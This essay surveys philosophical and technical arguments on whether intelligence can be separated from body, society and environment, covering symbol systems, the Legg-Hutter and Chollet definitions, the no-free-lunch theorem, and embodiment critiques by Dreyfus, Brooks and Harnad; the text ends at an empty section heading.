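# Can intelligence be separated from body, society and environment and trained on its own?

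## What the claim of separability says, and what its critics say

The separability claim is that researchers can specify, measure and train intelligence apart from body, emotion, social life, environment and goals. Most research on artificial intelligence assumes this, treating intelligence as a capacity that a machine could have without a body, a childhood, companions or wants of its own. According to the interdependence critique, intelligence arises from, and may consist in, relations among brain, body, other people and surroundings. Human intelligence, the only kind anyone knows well, has always come with all of these, and the two sides disagree about whether intelligence requires them.

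### Mitchell's critique

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the clearest short statement of the critique in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident, and the fourth is "Intelligence is all in the brain". She is criticising a view that took hold in psychology in the mid-twentieth century, which holds that the mind takes in, stores and processes information, and that the body matters only for perception and behaviour. If that view is right, anything that processes information in the right way can think. Mitchell finds this assumption in almost all AI work. She comments "No body needed!" on one example, a philosopher's estimate that a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software.

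She says AI researchers often aim for a "pure intelligence", free of emotion, irrationality and bodily needs such as food and sleep. She replies that "nothing in our knowledge of psychology or neuroscience" supports the idea that pure rationality can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape how people think and what they want. She cites the dense links between the brain structures for thinking and those for sensing and moving, and the bodily metaphors people use to talk about abstract things. She uses the same argument against the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

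Mitchell says that nothing supports the claim of separability, but she does not say that separation is impossible. She writes that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated, and she lists the question as open. Her evidence is also about people, and Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, are more careful about extending it to machines. Human learning relies on curiosity, on watching where others look, and on wanting to cooperate and imitate. They write that it would be hasty to assume that these are quirks of human design rather than features that any general intelligence would need to some degree. That seems fair, but it would be just as hasty to assume the reverse. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that nobody can understand human intelligence without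 considering the body, but that a general notion of intelligence should leave room for agents with other bodies or none.

One reader, in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, called embodied cognition (the view that thinking depends on the body) "a very slippery concept". If it means that concepts draw on several senses, some AI models already handle both images and text. If it means that thought involves perception and action, programs that learn by acting in a simulated world also perceive and act. Critics who appeal to embodied cognition need to say what a body supplies that these systems lack.

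### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Mitchell takes the opposing assumption from two founders of AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a prize lecture printed in 1976, they proposed that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that holds patterns, called symbols, that combine into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression stands for an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. General-purpose computers come very close to meeting this definition.

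"Sufficient" means that any symbol system can show general intelligence if it is large enough and organised in the right way. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as human action. Such behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to its environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

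Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Emil Post and Alonzo Church had started from different ideas of calculation and arrived at equivalent accounts of what a machine can compute, which suggested that the choice of machinery matters little. Newell and Simon also had two decades of programs as evidence. Logic Theorist, from 1956, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the standard treatise on formal logic. Chess programs went from only making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. The designers of another program, the General Problem Solver, tried to separate methods of solving problems from the details of any particular kind of problem, and took many of those methods from records of people thinking aloud. If one program can describe both a person and a computer solving a puzzle,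 the person's body starts to seem unimportant. Newell and Simon added that rival schools of psychology had produced nothing specific enough to compete.

The weak point is the choice of tasks. Researchers had, by their own account, begun with easy, well-structured ones, such as puzzles and games, where a body helps least.

Mitchell notes that the assumption about the body survived when neural networks displaced symbolic programs. The separability claim therefore does not depend on the hypothesis that first made it precise, and it still has defenders. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, published by Daily Nous, quotes a commentary in *Nature* in which four researchers at the University of California San Diego hold that, by reasonable standards, some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio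 (2026) traced their verdict to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

### Five meanings of "separable"

The word covers at least five claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the next.

- In measurement: intelligence is one quantity, so a single number can rank everything that has it. Weight works like this. Fitness does so less well, since a marathon runner and a weightlifter are both fit and no scale obviously puts one above the other.
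- In mechanism: intelligence has parts of its own. A car radio does, and a thief can take it without stopping the car. Fuel economy has none, because it comes from the engine, the tyres, the load and the driver together.
- In acquisition: a learner can gain intelligence without a body or company. People do learn the rules of chess alone from a book. Nobody learns to swim that way.
- In operation: intelligence works without body or company once it is there. An adult can add up a bill in her head, lying in the dark.
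- From goals: the same ability can serve any aim. A skilled driver can drive an ambulance or a getaway car.

Suppose the adult in the dark learned to add by counting on her fingers beside a teacher. Her arithmetic is then separable in operation, though in her case it was not separable in acquisition. Newell and Simon's position also supports separability in one sense but not another. Their symbol system can run without flesh, but they denied that any "intelligence principle" accounts for intelligence in all its forms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject that idea outright. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, a profile that a single scale cannot represent. Such a machine would count against separability in measurement,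 even though it would run perfectly well without a body.

### Causes and components

Dependence can also be causal or, more strongly, constitutive. A depends causally on B if B helps to produce A, and constitutively if B is part of what A is. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, describe a simple circuit made of a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. The circuit's ability to light a bulb depends causally on the person who wired it, but remains after that person leaves. It depends constitutively on the wire, so the circuit loses that ability if someone removes the wire.

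The difference matters because a cause may have substitutes. If a child's body and family help to cause intelligence, something else, such as a very large amount of text, might cause it too. But if they are part of what intelligence is, a machine without them has at best something different.

Barack and Jaegle defend the stronger view. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. They compare this to a circuit in which none of the six smaller combinations of parts can light a bulb. But a defender of separability can use the same circuit, because Barack and Jaegle grant that the battery alone is disposed to produce a current, and one can move the battery to another lamp. Whether intelligence is more like the light or the current depends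 a good deal on how one defines it, and defining it by success at tasks already favours the comparison with the light.

Critics of separability sometimes show that the body or environment affects thought and conclude that it is part of thought. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argue against this inference in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, call it the coupling-constitution fallacy. Their example, which their opponent Andy Clark retells in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, is a pencil that supposedly thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* also cautions that evidence of the body's influence on thought does not refute functionalism without further philosophical argument.

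Some defenders of embodied views answer that the line between cause and component is too sharp. *New mechanisms and the enactivist concept of constitution* describes a notion of constitution that extends over time and includes causes running in both directions. When two people waltz, for example, each partner's steps cause the other's, and both are part of the waltz. Critics of separability still have to show, case by case, that thinking works this way. The links Mitchell describes between brain structures show that thinking and sensing are coupled in people, but they don't settle whether one is a component of the other or only a cause.

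### How language models learn, and how researchers test them

Much of the newer evidence comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives every word (in practice, often every piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The model computes these probabilities with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In training, the network predicts the next word of a real text. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and a training program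 adjusts the weights to make the actual word more probable. These steps are repeated over a vast body of text. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, had about 175 billion weights.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the answers that earn a reward. The reward can come from the preferences of people who compare replies, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. With automatic checking, nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, point to chess and Go, where programs without a physical body became better than any human through trial and error.

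A language model is therefore a good candidate for separability in operation, but its case is ambiguous in acquisition. It never had a body, but it learned from text that people with bodies wrote for one another. One could say that it learned without a society, or that it learned from more of society than any child meets. Mitchell grants in her 2026 essay that language on this scale carries an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. Her argument now rests more on what she and others call jaggedness, meaning that the models do superbly on some problems and fail on others that a person would consider similar. Jaggedness is evidence that the models' abilities are not related to one another in the way human abilities are. It is not yet evidence that the missing body is the reason, since gaps in the training text or faults in the training method could also cause it.

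Researchers usually measure these abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. One benchmark, GSM8K, contains more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. A high score means little if the model has seen the items before. Mitchell reports that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A score also doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Newer models have since replaced these and may well handle such details. New items and altered versions of old ones are still good checks on any benchmark result.

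A more basic objection to benchmarks is that they can miss abilities such as learning from other people and working out how tasks fit together, even when every item is sound. The Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) reports that a working group that Mitchell convened with the neuroscientist John Krakauer contrasted the way AI companies break intelligence into small tasks with cognitive scientists' broader view, which includes these abilities.

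Transfer is improvement on untrained tasks caused by training on other tasks. A violinist shows transfer if she learns the viola faster than a beginner does, but not if she only gets better at the pieces she practises. If training strengthens one general capacity, the gains should reach tasks that differ from the training in content and form. If the gains reach only similar tasks, the training probably built particular skills. To tell which happened, experimenters need a comparison group, or a second copy of the model, that did not receive the training. In 2021, Mitchell called transfer to new situations a fundamental human ability and a still-open problem for machines.

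### Which evidence bears on which meaning

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | Whether any of the five readings is coherent, and what would count as a component | Whether anything real fits the theory |
| Correlations among test scores | Measurement | What produces the correlations |
| Injury and absence | Mechanism; also acquisition, if a limb or sense was missing from birth, and operation, if the loss came later | Whether a mind could do without all of these at once |
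| Trials of schooling or mental training | Acquisition, in part, through transfer | Learning without a body or company, since every participant has had both |
| Training experiments on AI models | Acquisition; separability from goals, if researchers vary the goal | Whether people learn in the same way |
| Observation of AI systems in use | Operation | How the systems came by their abilities |

Evidence from people cannot show that every possible intelligence needs a body, however many cases it covers. A single machine that became intelligent without a body would refute that claim, but the refutation works only if both sides accept that the machine is intelligent. To agree on that, they need a definition of intelligence that does not already assume an answer to whether it requires a body.

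## Definitions that treat intelligence as one quantity

Defining intelligence by results, without mentioning the body, avoids assuming whether intelligence requires a body. Three such definitions express intelligence as a single number. If one of them could rank every possible system, intelligence could be measured separately from body, society and environment. But each needs someone to decide what to count or how much each task matters, and that decision can change which system ranks higher.

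### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed measuring how small a target an agent hits. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it reached. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one reached}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

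An agent that lands in the top half scores 1 bit. Each further bit halves the size of the target, so an agent that lands in the top 1 in 1,024 (2^10) scores 10 bits. The formula works for any preferences, so it measures optimisation capability, the ability to find actions that score well on whatever objective is given.

A single attempt can give a misleading score, since the winner of a one-in-a-million lottery scores about 20 bits by luck. Averaging over many attempts reduces the effect of luck. Deciding what counts as a separate outcome is harder. Suppose an agent scores 10 bits by reaching the single best of 1,024 outcomes. If that outcome is then divided into 1,023 equally good variants, there are 2,046 outcomes, and half of them are as good as the one reached. The agent's score drops to 1 bit, although it did the same thing.

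### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) offered a general rule for weighting. They took the common element in expert definitions of intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it mathematically.

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

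The agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, which the model caps at 1. The environments are all those whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, using Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes a thing. Every extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum over all environments μ:

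$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but no examiner would accept it. They conclude that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for expecting simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, and without it the weights have to be set some other way.

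Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment, judges how likely each one is given what it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate the measure, because no program can work out K in general. Legg and Hutter present the measure as a definition and leave practical tests for later. They also wonder whether people would score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling the human senses.

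### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K has to be defined relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer whose language fixes all the lengths. For example, chess is simple in a language that has a built-in command for it.

For example, suppose the shortest programs for two environments are 1 and 2 bits long on one machine, so the environments have weights of 0.5 and 0.25. On a second machine the lengths are swapped, so the weights are too.

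| | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Total on first machine | Total on second machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| Agent Y | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.55 |

X is more intelligent on the first machine and Y on the second, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. They noted that any reference machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching between them changes complexities by a limited amount. But weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a 20-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of about a million. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple.

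Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large this effect can get, and concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective". Their proof starts from any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once it departs from it. Then they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and so gets most of the weight. Doing nothing can then score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The same construction can make AIXI perform badly. If the chosen policy is a bad one, an AIXI built on this machine still follows it, because it expects zero reward for doing anything else. That AIXI then gets nearly the lowest possible score on an ordinary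 reference machine.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Their theorems don't show that sensible reference machines would disagree much about real systems. But nobody has a principled account of which machines are sensible. One proposal was to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable weighting of this kind exists. Requiring a machine to translate easily into some standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard.

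One could try to rank agents without weighting environments by counting one agent as more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that, over all computable environments, no agent beats another in this sense. Wherever two agents first act differently, for either agent, some environment rewards its choice forever and gives the other nothing. Any ranking therefore has to favour some environments over others.

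### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the practice. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because plenty of training data or built-in knowledge can produce high performance at almost any single task. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent.

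Legg and Hutter would accept part of this, since an agent that learns quickly from its observations collects more reward. But they don't want computing resources in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would accept an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well enough, whereas on Chollet's definition such a table has acquired no skill.

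Chollet also gives a formula for how far a task goes beyond the practice. He takes the length of the shortest program that turns the best solution from practice into a solution of the new task, and divides it by the length of the shortest solution written from scratch. A result near 0 means that practice almost supplies the answer, and a result of 1 means that it doesn't help. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) finds the same weakness here as in universal intelligence, which is that the result depends on the choice of programming language. In his example, the two lengths are 1 and 100, so the ratio is 1/100. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. Nobody would choose such a language, and Gurevich grants that one could settle on a language with as little built in as possible.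 He likes Chollet's informal idea but finds the formal version unconvincing.

Gurevich also presented the definition to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist with a rival concept called educability. Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon it was supposed to correspond to. One could ask the same of the other two definitions, since none of the three is based on a study of how abilities occur together in real systems.

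### The no-free-lunch theorem

All three definitions favour some outcomes, environments or tasks over others. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, shows that if all possible problems count equally instead, no method of learning or searching does better on average than any other.

For example, if each of three closed boxes holds a red or a blue ball, there are eight possible arrangements. A learner opens two boxes and guesses the colour in the third. Whatever colours the learner sees, two arrangements remain, one with red in the third box and one with blue. The rule "guess the colour you saw last" is right in four of the eight arrangements, and so are "guess the other colour" and "always guess red".

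Now suppose that the person filling the boxes uses balls of a single colour nine times out of ten. The first rule is then right at least nine times in ten, and the second at most one time in ten. The theorem assumes that every arrangement is equally likely, which would make the past useless for predicting the future. Legg and Hutter reply to critics that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because its weights are unequal. They leave open whether a related theorem might limit what computable agents can score, but say they know of none.

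So the theorem allows for a system that is good at a great many things, provided that the world has regularities and the system's assumptions match them. This partly supports critics of separability, because it means that no learner is good in every environment. But it doesn't show that intelligence needs a body, because the matching regularities could be as broad as the laws of physics, which apply to a computer as much as to a child.

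### LeCun, Hassabis and "superhuman adaptable intelligence"

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether people have general intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

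Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. He used "general" to mean that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In that sense, he said, human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

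Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than they seem to, because Hassabis is talking about what a system could learn with unlimited resources and LeCun about what people manage with the resources they have. Hassabis's standard is easy to meet, since an ordinary office computer is also approximately a Turing machine. It also depends on the environment more than he suggests, because a person who wants to get closer to unlimited memory needs paper. LeCun's example shows that people are worse at chess than machines, but it doesn't show that they can learn only a narrow range of things.

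LeCun and three colleagues set out his side at length the following February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited time, memory and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also reject all seven definitions of general intelligence they examine. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments. They call Chollet's inconsistent because he describes human intelligence as general but admits that this is true only "in a limited sense".

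They propose replacing the concept of general intelligence with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system that divides finite resources among more tasks has less for each. For example, they argue that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

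That argument works if the tasks have little in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete. How much useful tasks share is an empirical question, which the no-free-lunch theorem can't settle. Measuring learning instead of performance doesn't avoid the theorem, because the theorem is about methods of learning. If their proposal is feasible, it is because they restrict it to tasks that people can do or that have some use, and they don't define "use". Their single measure also has the old problem that someone must decide how much each task counts, for example when one system learns languages faster and another learns surgery faster.

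### Strange intelligence and averages

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but they disagree with them about adding up the results. If someone lists every type of task, gives each a weight and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that another, about equally plausible model will always give a very different number. Leike and Hutter prove something similar for one family of weights, though their proofs use implausible machines.

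Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange" rather than ranking it above or below people. They mean only that it is unlike human intelligence, which they call "familiar". On this view, an error that no person would make doesn't prove that a program lacks intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack it. For example, image-recognition programs can mislabel a picture after tiny alterations that people can't see, which critics have taken as proof that the programs understand nothing. Successes call for the same caution, so a high score on an IQ test is much weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person.

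They accept that some comparisons are possible, such as that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard. They also say that the more weakly abilities correlate, the more information a single number loses. People's scores on different tests do correlate, which is why psychologists speak of a general factor. One number may therefore be a tolerable summary of people's abilities but a poor one of machines'.

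A number can also be useful without corresponding to anything inside the system, just as a country can have an average income that no one in it earns. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose evaluating AI models by generality, which they define as expected performance averaged over a range of tasks. They argue that this requires no hidden property called intelligence to explain the scores. If they are right, intelligence could be measured separately even if the mechanism behind it can't be separated. They add that two models could have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Their average, too, depends on how often each task appears, which someone has to decide.

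### Where the agent stops

The definitions also require a boundary between the agent and everything else. If a ship reaches the one harbour in 1,024 that its owner wanted, the voyage counts as 10 bits of optimisation power. The formula can't divide those bits among the captain, the chart and the local pilot.

Legg and Hutter's model sharply separates the agent from its environment. The agent is a rule that turns the history of observations, rewards and actions into the next action, and nothing in the environment can alter the rule. Hunger or a blow to the head can reach the agent only as an observation or a reward. Rewards also come from the environment, although Legg and Hutter concede that in people they are internal, like the pain of touching something hot. They put rewards in the environment because an agent in control of its own rewards could set them to the maximum, which they compare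 to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment.

Applied to a person, this puts much of the body in the environment, along with pleasure and pain. The definition is compatible with intelligence depending heavily on all of them, but it rests on the assumption that one can describe the agent without them, which is disputed in the interdependence critique. The value V also belongs to an agent and an environment together, much as Barack and Jaegle say intelligence belongs to an agent in its context. Legg and Hutter get a property of the agent alone by summing V over all environments, which requires weights that depend on the reference machine.

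Chollet's definition needs a second line, between what a system knew at the start and what it learned afterwards. If a language model's training text counts as experience, the model needed an enormous amount of practice and looks inefficient. If the trained model is the starting point, and the only experience is a few examples in the question, the same model can look very efficient. The same problem arises with a ten-year-old who solves a new puzzle at the first attempt. To say how efficiently she learned, we first have to decide whether her ten years of living in a body and among other people count as prior knowledge or as practice.

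## Arguments that intelligence needs a body, a society or an environment

Legg and Hutter assume that one can describe an agent apart from its body and surroundings. Since the 1960s, some philosophers, roboticists and biologists have denied this or argued that an agent separated from its body and surroundings could not be intelligent.

### Knowing which facts matter

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was teaching at MIT when its AI laboratory was young. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that the laboratory's head, Marvin Minsky, expected a few million facts about objects and their uses to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought storing the facts would be easy compared with knowing which ones mattered at a given moment. One version of this difficulty is the frame problem. When something in the world changes, a program that keeps a description of the world has to work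 out which of its stored facts still hold.

Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus's argument against them runs as follows:

1. To use a frame, a program must first recognise what situation it is in.
2. To recognise the situation, it must pick out the relevant features, which takes another frame, and so on without end.
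3. So stored descriptions alone can't tell a program what is relevant.
4. People can tell because their needs, interests and bodily skills make some things stand out and call for a response.
5. So a machine with everyday intelligence would need something like those needs and skills.

Dreyfus takes the fourth step from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. When someone has learned her way around a city, the streets look different to her, and the turn she needs stands out without her consulting a list of facts about the city.

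The regress in the first three steps is a serious problem for programs that look up explicit descriptions, the kind Minsky had in mind. A language model processes the whole passage at once instead of first choosing a frame, so a mention of a birthday makes "candles" more probable without any rule about parties. This is closer to Dreyfus's picture of skill than to Minsky's. Language models do misjudge relevance, as they did with the undersized kiwis, but they don't get stuck in a regress.

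The last step is weaker because it goes from how people do something to how anything must do it. Dreyfus only asks researchers to "consider the possibility" that embodied beings work this way. He could reply that a language model gets its sense of relevance second-hand, from writers who had bodies. If so, his argument still counts against separating intelligence from the body while it is being acquired, but no longer against separating it once it is in operation.

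### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued from evolution in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can sense and move. He also argued that such a creature needs no detailed internal model of the world because it can look at the world itself. He concluded that researchers should build simple but complete creatures and add abilities in layers. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third steered it towards distant places.

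The review *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a passage in which Rodney Brooks objects to the assumption that a machine needs an objective model of the world in which it identifies every individual thing and tracks it over time. The passage suggests that his target was narrower than critics often thought, since they took him to be rejecting every kind of internal representation.

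Dreyfus considers Brooks's approach an important advance, but not a solution to the frame problem. The robots respond only to a few fixed features their designers chose, so they never have to work out what is relevant. Brooks later joined the philosopher Daniel Dennett in a project to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak and handle objects. Dreyfus reports that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett blamed the failure on a shortage of graduate students. Whatever the cause, giving a machine a body isn't enough to make it intelligent.

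A body may not be necessary either. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, points out that operating systems and databases are also real environments, where a program can act and observe the results. Experiments there also cost much less than experiments with robots, according to the paper.

The evolutionary premise also has a problem, because the time evolution took over a step shows only how hard that step was for evolution, which had to start from cells that needed food. Engineers can start elsewhere. Computers played good chess long before robots could cross a cluttered room, so at least some reasoning can be built before movement. All existing intelligent agents are organisms, but Ma and Narayanan argue that this doesn't show that intelligence requires an organism. They still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because an environment that is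 both rich and consistent is hard to simulate.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who studies how robots can learn as infants do, doubts that the question has a general answer. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), he says that each intelligence suits the problems of its own environment. Ants, for example, cope with climates and chemicals that people could not. He considers a body central to solving physical problems, but perhaps less so for an entity whose problems have little to do with physics. On this view, a machine could lack human-like intelligence because it has no body and still be intelligent in its own environment.

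### Symbols and what they stand for

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. A learner who knew no other language could follow the definitions from entry to entry forever without finding out what any word means. He thinks a computer that only handles symbols is in the same position:

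1. A program manipulates symbols according to their shapes, by rules that don't mention what the symbols stand for.
2. Definitions in terms of other symbols only supply more shapes.
3. So the symbols have meaning for the people who read them, but not for the program.
4. To understand something, a system needs symbols that have meaning for the system itself.
5. So it must connect at least some of its symbols to things by a route that doesn't consist of more symbols.

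Harnad proposes connecting words to things through the senses. A system learns to recognise horses and stripes by perceiving them, and attaches names to them. It can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Only some words need a direct connection to perception, and the argument has little bearing on whether intelligence also needs a body that gets hungry or the company of others.

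Many current models take in images as well as text. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that Harnad doesn't think this helps, because the images also reach the model as statistics. In his view, the learner has merely exchanged a Chinese–Chinese dictionary for a Chinese–image one. But the brain also receives only electrical pulses from the eye, so Harnad has to explain why those pulses count as perception when a camera's signals don't. Others think text may be enough, because a model's internal states could come to correspond systematically to things in the world, a possibility researchers have since tested.

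The fourth step is about understanding, so the argument needs another premise to reach a conclusion about intelligence. A chess program beats every human without understanding what its symbol for a knight means. If we define intelligence by results, as Legg and Hutter do, grounding matters only if a system performs worse without it.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence requires grounding but deny that grounding requires a body. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and they count a system as intelligent if it has four capacities.

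| Capacity | Does it need grounding? | How a program without a body could have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | Yes, so that some states count as better than others | By having a goal tied to outcomes in its environment |
| Prediction | No | By learning patterns, as language models do |
| Understanding of causes | Yes, through acting and seeing the results | By acting in a digital environment with consistent rules |
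| Learning from experience | Yes, through feedback about which outcomes are good | By reinforcement learning |

They argue that a system with all four capacities would satisfy five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. If so, and if a program without a body can have all four, then intelligence doesn't need a body. To establish that intelligence does need grounding, they have to show that nothing can be intelligent without the three grounded capacities. They argue that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but this argument is only as strong as the definitions.

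In one thought experiment, a language model on a server tries to earn money online by fixing code and selling small software tools. A cooperative person transfers the money, verifies identities and gets past the checks that websites use to block bots. The program has no body, but it depends on customers, a legal system and a helper who does have one. If the example works, it makes a much stronger case for separating intelligence from the body than from society.

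Ma and Narayanan also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire a sense of how physical objects behave. But they argue that an agent can be intelligent without that sense if its environment isn't physical.

### Bodies that keep themselves going

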